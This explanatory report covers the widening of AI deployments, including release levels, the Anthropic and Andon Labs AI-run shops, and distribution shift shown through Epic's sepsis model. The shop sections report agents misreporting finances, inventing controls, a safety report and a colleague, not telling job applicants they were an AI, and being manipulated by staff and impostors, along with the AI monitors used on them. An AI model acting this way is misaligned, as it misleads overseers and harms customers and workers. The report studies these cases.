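# Confined deployment and wide release of AI systems: what changes for safety and oversight

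## What do "confined" and "wide" mean for a deployed AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is deployed when it goes into real use. In a confined deployment, a known group of people uses the system in a known setting, and a contract, access control or both keep everyone else out. In a wide release, the general public or any paying customer can get the system and use it for purposes the developer does not select. Many products start confined and widen later. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool goes to other hospitals, a coding assistant for one firm's engineers goes on general sale, or a robotaxi service adds a city. Widening matters for safety because nearly everything known about the system at that point comes from the earlier, narrower setting.

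### Models, products and learning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes models from systems. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. In current AI, its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which are adjusted during training. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable: a chat window, filters, web access, connections to other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. A product is a system offered to users. The same model can be used in many products with different filters, tools and customers, so testing the model alone leaves much of any given product untested.

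A general-purpose model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. In pre-training, the developer runs it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. When a customer later types a question, the model uses its weights without changing them, a process called inference.

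A frozen system keeps the same parameters while it is in use. An updating system is retrained, continuously or at intervals, on data from its own use, as a film recommender is if it refits itself each night to the day's clicks. In practice, the distinction is less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who keep fine-tuning models after deployment and who connect them to databases of recent facts. A frozen model that reads such a database can answer differently on Friday than it did on Monday, and a developer can put a new model behind an unchanged product name. The behaviour of the whole product may therefore drift even when the model's parameters are frozen, and the world it works in may also change.

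### Narrow, confined, contained

"Narrow", "confined" and "contained" mean different things, though people often talk as if a system with one of these properties had them all. A narrow system does one task, or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. Narrowness is a property of the system itself, whereas confinement depends on how the system is used. Containment means technical barriers that keep a system from acting outside its permitted environment. A common barrier is a sandbox, which cuts off the internet or limits the files the system can change.

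A system can be narrow, confined or contained without being the other two. The spam filter in a large e-mail service is narrow because it does one task, but a billion people may depend on it. A general-purpose model that its developer licenses to only fifty customers is confined, but it isn't narrow, since it can both draft contracts and repair software. A public chatbot that runs its users' code in a sealed environment is contained, but neither narrow nor confined. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) might run a small shop in the office where its makers test it. It is confined to one site and familiar customers, but it isn't very contained if it can spend money and write to outside suppliers.

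An early commercial case shows how easily "narrow" and "confined" can be confused. In 2020 OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to approved users only. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, writes that the company did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots on it, but that its documentation treated a chatbot for mathematics questions as probably acceptable. A customer could make one by placing each user's question beneath a few sample questions and answers. In one sample, a user asks about a presidential candidate and the bot replies that it only does mathematics. The hope was that the model would continue the pattern, and OpenAI could in theory tell from the incoming prompts if the customer strayed from the permitted use.

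The product looks narrow, but the underlying model can still discuss presidential candidates, so it is more accurate to call this a general-purpose model confined to one task. If the template around GPT-3 breaks, strangers get access to a general-purpose model, whereas a broken login on a chess program only lets them play chess.

Much existing risk management practice assumes that an AI system has a narrow use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards were written before general-purpose systems existed. An early step in managing risk is to write down what the system is for. Lawyers call the use stated by the provider the intended purpose, and it determines many of the provider's legal duties. This statement covers nearly everything a spam filter can do, but only a small part of what a general-purpose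 model can do. For a general-purpose model, the organisation must also foresee misuse. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for foreseeing misuse immature, because what these models can do depends on the prompt, the tools attached and the software around them.

### The dimensions of deployment scope

"Confined" and "wide" describe a system's deployment scope, which varies on several scales: who may use the system, in what numbers, where, for what tasks, and with what powers to act. Whether the developer can withdraw the system also matters, because it determines how much harm a mistake on any of these scales will do.

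A system's users may be the developer's own staff, a list of vetted customers, or anyone with an e-mail address. Trusted access, used in the restricted model releases of 2026, is a mixed arrangement. The developer checks some users' identity and purpose, then gives them a stronger or less restricted version than everyone else gets.

*Environment and inputs.* Engineers of automated vehicles write down an operational design domain, which lists the conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) in which the system is meant to work. Few other products have such an explicit list, but all are meant to work under certain conditions. A distribution shift occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ from those its developer built and tested it on. Even a new scanner in the same hospital can cause one.

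*Tasks.* OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and disallowed others, such as spam. It would judge a third group, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

Two systems may run on identical weights but have different powers to act. For example, one drafts a refund for a clerk to approve, while the other pays it out itself.

Confined and wide deployments differ in how often the system is used. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses. In an office that makes 200 requests a day, it will occur about once every 500 days. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, it will occur about 100 times a day. The fault rate is the same, but someone now needs a way to handle the fault.

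*Withdrawal.* A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off. A developer that hands over a copy with a time-limited licence key can let the key lapse. Once the parameters are available for public download, nobody can recall every copy.

A product can widen on one of these dimensions while staying confined on the others. A robotaxi company may let the public book rides while keeping its cars to the same few streets. A hospital may let the same doctors use a tool on children as well as adults. A software firm may let its coding assistant merge changes without approval. Google's image-analysis service had a face-recognition feature that was confined on two dimensions, because it worked only on a particular set of celebrities and only for customers Google approved. Changes like those at the hospital and the software firm are easy to miss because they involve no new customers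 and so tend not to be announced.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Widening deployment along any dimension changes the use or the environment, so someone has to check whether the argument still holds.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers usually widen access along a familiar route, though many products stop partway and some skip steps.

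| Step | Who can use the system | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff, with or without a later release | Full view of use; can stop at once |
| Single customer site | One organisation's people | Contract terms; the view depends on whose machines run the system |
| Limited preview | Customers the developer has picked or approved | Accounts, monitoring, power to revoke access |
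| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or an API (an interface for other software) | Monitoring, filters, bans, fixes that reach everyone; no choice of who comes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Licence terms; no monitoring and no recall |

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit what users can get a system to do. The last step, releasing open weights (parameters published for download), differs in kind from the earlier ones because a user can remove the refusals and filters and run the model without monitoring.

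This way of thinking draws on two pieces of work. The better known is by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the split between "open" and "closed" models, the main subject of public argument at the time, with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Moving towards the open end makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study and leaves less power concentrated in a few rich companies, but it also weakens the developer's control over the system's risks. Solaiman separates these levels from the choice between gated access, where the developer selects who gets in, and public access. GPT-3 was gated and ran through an API. A developer can also gate a download, but that gate is weak because a recipient can pass the file on.

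Unlike the other five levels, staged release is a process of moving from one level to another. The standard example is OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which the company published in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. In 2022, Stability AI similarly planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

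Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, had approached the problem differently a year before the gradient was proposed. Debate at the time concerned which research results to publish. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use remotely. Partial publication therefore works badly. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

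The alternative is structured access, in which the developer lets people use the system without giving them the information behind it. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the system and can be built into the software or into procedures such as vetting applicants. It also requires modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Both are far easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's servers. Some products need their own copy of the model because, like cars, they can't count on a good connection. The developer then has to rely on weaker protections inside the copy.

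An obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a company with a commercial interest decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy would let people use the system without giving them a say in how others use it, and that such a say would require governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access. This reply is sound, but it depends on institutions that structured access does not itself create, and the objection still largely holds until they exist.

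Bengio and colleagues now use a refined version of this vocabulary. "Deployment" is putting a system into operational use, internally or externally, and external deployment includes private customers as well as the public. "Release" is making a model available for others to use, study, modify or build on. Their scale has seven levels instead of six. It separates an API that only answers requests from one that also lets customers fine-tune the model, and it divides downloadable models by whether they come with code and training data and under what restrictions. They treat staged release as a strategy of releasing a model to progressively larger groups, rather than as a level on the scale. In current use, the term also implies a decision at each step to continue, stop or withdraw. For GPT-2, the stages were successively larger models.

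Even a seven-level scale describes only what a developer has made available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning whether people can use the system in practice. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone may download the weights, but running the model at full precision and full context length takes 12 specialised processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $300,000 before the cost of servers. Releasing weights gives up the most control, yet a closed model behind a free chat window can reach far more people, including people with bad intentions and no technical skill. *Beyond Release* therefore treats the scale of distribution as a separate factor in managing risk.

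### Two quick answers

Opening a system that has worked in one setting to new places, users and uses raises the practical questions of which test results still hold, which risks are new, who can still monitor the system, and who is accountable for it. People in the field often give one of two short answers.

A confined system isn't necessarily safe. Confinement keeps most strangers out and usually leaves someone able to shut the system down. But it limits only who uses the system and where, and an agent that can delete records or make payments can do serious damage at a single site. The limits also don't always hold, as Stability AI found, and users of a gated service can share a password or a screen. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, so a lack of known problems may mean that few people have looked for them.

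The other answer is that release is how one learns. This has merit. Solaiman notes that some effects may not be detectable before deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that standard tests miss risks from new domains and novel tasks, and that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. But learning from use requires someone who can see how the system is used and act on what they find. A hospital that extends a tool to children can stop the next morning if errors mount. A developer that publishes weights will also hear about errors, perhaps from many more people, but by then it cannot recall the copies.

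## What happened when an AI shopkeeper left the office it was tested in?

The move from confined to wide deployment is easiest to follow in a single product. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models running a snack shop for its staff. By September 2026, its partner in the experiment, a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs, was offering outside businesses the software behind a family of AI-run shops. The agent's model, tools and name changed along the way, but Andon Labs was involved at every stage, and the two companies and several journalists have documented much of what went wrong.

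| Stage | What widened | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Nothing yet: one fridge, one company's staff | Both companies, and the customers themselves |
| More offices, 2025 | Places, number of users, tools | Andon Labs by hand and with AI monitors; a person made the purchases |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, late 2025 | Users: reporters trying to break it | The reporters, in a setting outside Anthropic's control |
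| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Users (the public), tasks, spending power, authority over staff | Andon Labs, as the legal employer |
| Pion, September 2026 | Who operates the agents, and for what business | Each owner, through a supervising agent |

### The office shop

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time.

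Claudius had little power to act. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge by hand and acted as the wholesaler without revealing this to the agent. Its email tool could not send real email. The shop was contained as well as confined, because a foolish order could reach no one outside Andon Labs.

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

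Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, but staff persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The model's training had prepared it for dangerous requests but not for haggling. Anthropic suspects that the same training, which rewards helpfulness, made it too eager to please.

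Corrections to Claudius's behavior did not last. An employee questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when staff questioned this it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. The claims stopped after it wrote notes of an imaginary meeting at which security had explained the affair as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this. It did no harm in the office, because the customers knew they were dealing with software and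 challenged the claim, but a stranger might have believed it and waited for the delivery.

### More machines and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the experiment, which added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. The customers were still Anthropic employees. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gained a system for customer records, a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and counts this among the changes that helped most. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

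Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways, but this addition was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full value of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Counting the requests that a supervising agent blocks is of little use without also counting those it approves.

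Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so that it had to go through a person before every purchase.

Customers provided a second, unplanned check. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague intervened, pointing out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. In a third case, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

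The staff who shopped there also make the improved figures harder to interpret. Anthropic admits that the results improved partly because staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the fall in discounts may therefore reflect fewer attempts rather than an agent better at refusing them.

Meanwhile, Andon Labs was running a wider network. In August 2025, according to its *Safety Report* (2025), the network had seven machines in the offices of several AI and AI-adjacent companies, more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs' staff.

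Those staff could still check almost every customer interaction by hand, which works only while a network is small. They could not read everything else the agents produced, such as their reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so they used AI monitors that read short overlapping stretches of text as it appeared and reported anything obviously harmful. Short stretches take little compute to check, but a monitor that sees only a few messages often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. The company therefore also had a reasoning model periodically review long stretches of the record for misbehaviour that develops more slowly.

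During a "Happy Hour" it had invented, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent agreed to issue $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought, a paper loss of $49,000. It was also taking special orders at $1 each, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent turned to Andon Labs for guidance only when someone asked whether the shop could afford all this. It estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and eventually cancelled them. Even then, its message listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection", so an overseer who relied on the agent's own summary would have misjudged the shop's finances.

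Some agents made up controls that were not in place. One, running on GPT-5, insisted that it used a script that filled an Amazon basket and then stopped for a person to click the final button, but Andon Labs had given it no such script. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, was asked for the latest safety inspection report. It made up a summary of one and added a link to a file that did not exist.

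Human review stopped two of the errors. A customer who claimed a budget of $1 million got an agent to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms, but a reviewer held back the email. In the summer of 2025, other users copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only users' names, so it could hardly have told the impostors from the employee. No order went out, because a person still had to make the purchase. Andon Labs wrote that it would keep people in this role for high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand such tricks. Yet *Andon Labs*, the start-up's profile on the website of its early backer Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". That may be right in the long run, since nobody can approve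 every act of thousands of agents, but human review worked in these two cases.

### The newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic had noticed that its own staff were attacking the shop less often. It wanted new people for red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), so it handed control of Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. The reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. The group of users grew only slightly, but the new users were very different because they did not work for Anthropic, had not grown bored with the shop, and would get a better story if it failed than if it made a profit.

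Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports, reports that the AI shopkeeper went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The loss was small, with published figures ranging from "hundreds of dollars" to "over $1,000". These figures may not conflict, since one could come from an earlier count or from a different way of counting the free goods.

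This stage is the closest to a fair comparison because it used the set-ups from Anthropic's office with new customers. The improved shop had mostly stopped losing money when its customers were colleagues who had tired of the game, but that record was a poor guide to what the reporters could do. Slashdot's summary does not separate the older set-up from the newer one, so it does not show how much the second phase's changes protected the shop.

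### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs was more impressed by the office results. In June, after the machine at Anthropic had been operating for a year, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an interest in saying so, and he was describing a fridge that served familiar customers. By then, his company had been running a harder test for two months.

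Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco shopping district. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired two people. The deployment was wider in scope than the office test in nearly every way. Anyone could walk in, the agent could spend money in the outside world, and its decisions affected people's working lives.

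Some of the new failures could not have happened with an office fridge. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It also interviewed job applicants without telling them at the outset that their boss would be an AI. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, says that when one applicant remarked that he could not see the interviewer's face, Luna answered that it was an AI and had none. The question of disclosure never came up at Anthropic because everybody there knew Claudius was an AI.

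Accounts differ on how much Luna decided alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice, claims that Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, as well as changes to work schedules, without prior human approval. Given the invented Amazon script, an agent's account of its own workings is weak evidence. A reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, got the impression that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Luna's autonomy probably varied by task. It could buy stock with its card, but Petersson told Business Insider, SFist's source, that staff had helped with the lease and permits, and bzh.life reports that the start-up's team handled personnel matters.

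The clerks corrected Luna too, much as Anthropic's staff had corrected Claudius. Slashdot quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which found a clerk who sometimes ignored an instruction to check the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. A less experienced or more obedient employee might have left the floor or tried to remove the cover. The clerk nonetheless called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also said it was almost as if he were running the shop while an AI kept a checklist.

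The shop's finances were poor. By late April it had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives the same figure as money spent, which is not the same as a loss because the shop was fitted out that month. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. It had told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. In September SFGate's reporter found the balance down to $60,000, with revenue well below the cost of running the AI model, and no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. Even that balance may make the business look better than it was, since Andon Labs pays the employees and may not charge all of their wages to Luna.

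These losses had a different cause from the earlier ones. Claudius lost money because customers exploited it, whereas Luna had too few customers. The office test had not revealed this problem, despite months of clever attacks by staff. People who work beside an AI-run fridge will buy from it for fun, but a boutique has to attract strangers from the street.

In August 2026 Luna made headlines for firing an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a slower process with more human involvement. The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no formal step until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the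 company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson commented that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That is a good reason to be wary of the company's account, though it makes the company's agent look less capable than the headlines did. The founders had written that they would monitor every interaction, yet the lateness went on for months before they intervened. Someone may have seen every late arrival, but during that time nobody took it as their job to respond. The worker had protection that did not depend on Luna, because Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay.

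Forgetting was a recurring problem for these agents. Claudius went back to its discount codes within days, and Luna lost its attendance policy. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent named Mona on Google's Gemini model. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays Associated Press figures of $5,700 in sales within about a month, against more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the context window, because once an old order drops out of it, the agent has no record of placing that order. The weakness appeared in models from two developers and persisted through several upgrades, so it probably comes from running such agents for months rather than from a quirk of one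 model.

### Other people's businesses

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was offering other companies Pion, the platform it uses to run its own shops. According to iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report from the middle of that month, Pion gives an agent a secure terminal, email, a telephone line, a browser and banking. The company had developed Pion internally for more than a year, and its vending machines, Andon Market, the café and some radio stations all run on it. Andon Labs acknowledges that the agents still make mistakes and the businesses still lose money. Access is by waiting list, with grants for some teams that test the platform, so in this report's terms Pion is a limited preview and not yet a wide release.

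Andon Labs is offering Pion to other firms although the platform has yet to produce a profitable shop. In a post titled "Why we built Pion", quoted by Slashdot, the company says it wants to see many more experiments, in many more fields, than it could run itself. That makes sense as research, but it also means that customers will find the platform's faults in their own businesses, where their own money and staff are involved.

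The largest change is in who monitors the agents. At every earlier shop, Andon Labs staff, who knew the agents' habits, could read the logs and step in. An owner on Pion sets a general direction and gets news of the business through Andonos, an agent that keeps the others on course. The owner can intervene at any level but doesn't have to. Earlier agents failed at both supervision and reporting. Seymour Cash, also a supervising agent, approved most of what it should have questioned. The Happy Hour agent's report to its overseers counted $1,000 that the customer had paid out of his own free credit. If Andonos has similar faults, an owner may learn of problems late or get too favorable an account of them. Owners will also need to decide whether a person approves payments, as at Anthropic, and who is responsible for a contract that an agent should not have signed.

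### Limits of the evidence

The model, its tools and its tasks changed along with the setting over the five stages, so the results can't isolate the effect of widening. Between the first shop and the fourth, the model went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.6, a corporate card and a telephone line replaced an email tool that reached nobody, and the task grew from stocking a fridge to managing people. Petersson told KTVU that the company would keep replacing the model in Andon Market as better ones came out, so the model isn't fixed even within that shop. Better models probably hid some of the damage done by the wider setting, while harder tasks probably added damage unrelated to it. Nobody gave a human manager $100,000 and a similar shop on the same street for comparison, and new boutiques run by people often lose money.

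There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that some failures, such as the undisclosed AI interviewer and the shortage of customers, appeared only after the setting changed. The office trial could not have revealed them, however long it ran.

All of these failures also cost little. The newsroom lost a fridge's worth of goods, the $49,000 existed only on paper, and the budget for Andon Market capped what Luna could waste. Andon Labs had chosen businesses in which a bad decision usually leads to excess stock, such as too many candles. It also kept people involved in decisions where a mistake could have cost more, such as purchases in the office shops and the dismissal at Andon Market. The low losses are therefore little evidence of how an agent would do without those people, or in a business where a single wrong order can injure someone.

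## Do test results from the original setting hold in a new one?

Every test of an AI system uses a set of cases. A hospital scores a diagnostic tool on last year's patients, and the record of Anthropic's office shop consists of requests from Anthropic's own staff. The results are evidence about similar cases. How far they apply to another hospital, or to a shop on a public street, depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones, and statisticians can describe that difference fairly exactly.

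### What a test measures

Suppose a system f receives an input x, such as a patient's temperature and laboratory values, and the right answer is y, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. A loss function L assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test setting produces pairs of inputs and right answers with certain frequencies, which together form a probability distribution P. The developer wants to know the expected loss,

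R(P) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

which is the average loss over everything the setting could produce. Since the developer can observe only a sample, they take the average over that. The larger the sample, the closer this average tends to come to R(P).

In another hospital, the pairs of inputs and right answers occur with different frequencies, Q, and the expected loss is R(Q). Collecting more cases from the old hospital, where the frequencies are P, makes the estimate of R(P) more precise but does not bring it closer to R(Q). Ten years without incident at one site are therefore weaker evidence about a second site than they seem. Distribution shift is the difference between P and Q. It can affect the inputs, the base rates or what counts as the right answer, and often all three at once.

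*Changed inputs.* The new setting may have more elderly patients or a different scanner, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report of an engineering panel on robots and vehicles, gives the example of a model trained on simulated 1080p images that fails because the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Testers who know how much more or less common each kind of input is in the new setting can sometimes correct for the change by weighting the old test cases to match. This works only for inputs that the old setting produced, so testers can't reweight a test on adults to cover children.

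When only the *base rate* changes, positive cases look the same as before but make up a different share of the total. The table below shows how this affects a detector with 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of positive cases) and 95% specificity (it raises none for 95% of negative cases).

| Out of 10,000 cases | 20% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 2,000 | 100 |
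| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all cases judged correctly | 94% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same detector. It would be useful in a specialist clinic, where one patient in five has the disease. In a general screening programme, about six in seven alarms would be false, and staff might soon start ignoring them. Overall accuracy is slightly higher in screening, because most cases there are negative and the detector is good at identifying negatives. Reporting only accuracy would make the move from clinic to screening look like an improvement.

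The same input can call for a different output in the new setting, which statisticians call concept shift. For example, two hospitals may define a disease differently, or a content filter may move to a country with other laws. Reweighting doesn't help because the old answers are wrong for the new setting, so someone has to label cases again.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The best-documented case involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

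Researchers usually score such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 from a test on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alarm in 18% of those stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of its alarms were right, so a doctor would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

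The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Such a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when an alarm is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. The hospital wanted to know which patients had sepsis, whether or not anyone had noticed, and Epic's test did not measure that.

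The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside tests of the same model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. A good alarm would be most valuable in these hospitals.

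Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a second version that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

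| Health system | Sepsis among patients analysed | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Specificity | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were roughly in line with what outsiders found. But the settings still differ a great deal. If Michigan had used Emory's alarm score of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The last column shows that Michigan's alarms were right less often than MetroHealth's. Base rates alone would predict the opposite, since sepsis was more than twice as common in the Michigan group, but the model flagged many more of Michigan's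 patients who did not have sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity may therefore change in a new setting, although the worked example assumes they stay the same. One reason is that sepsis is harder to identify among sicker patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study at the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.95 for emergency patients whom triage staff had rated "less urgent" and 0.74 for those rated "immediate". A septic patient is easy to tell from someone with a sprained ankle, but much harder to tell from someone who is critically ill for another reason, and a hospital with sicker patients has to make that harder distinction more often.

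Dutta and colleagues also isolated the effect of changing what counts as a right answer. They scored the same model on the same 198,494 encounters against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one the group had used to train the model, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The quality-reporting definition gave the highest AUC, but alarms were more precise under the training definition. A hospital that buys such a model because of one published figure needs to know which definition was used to calculate it and whether its own doctors would use the same one.

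### How typical is the sepsis model?

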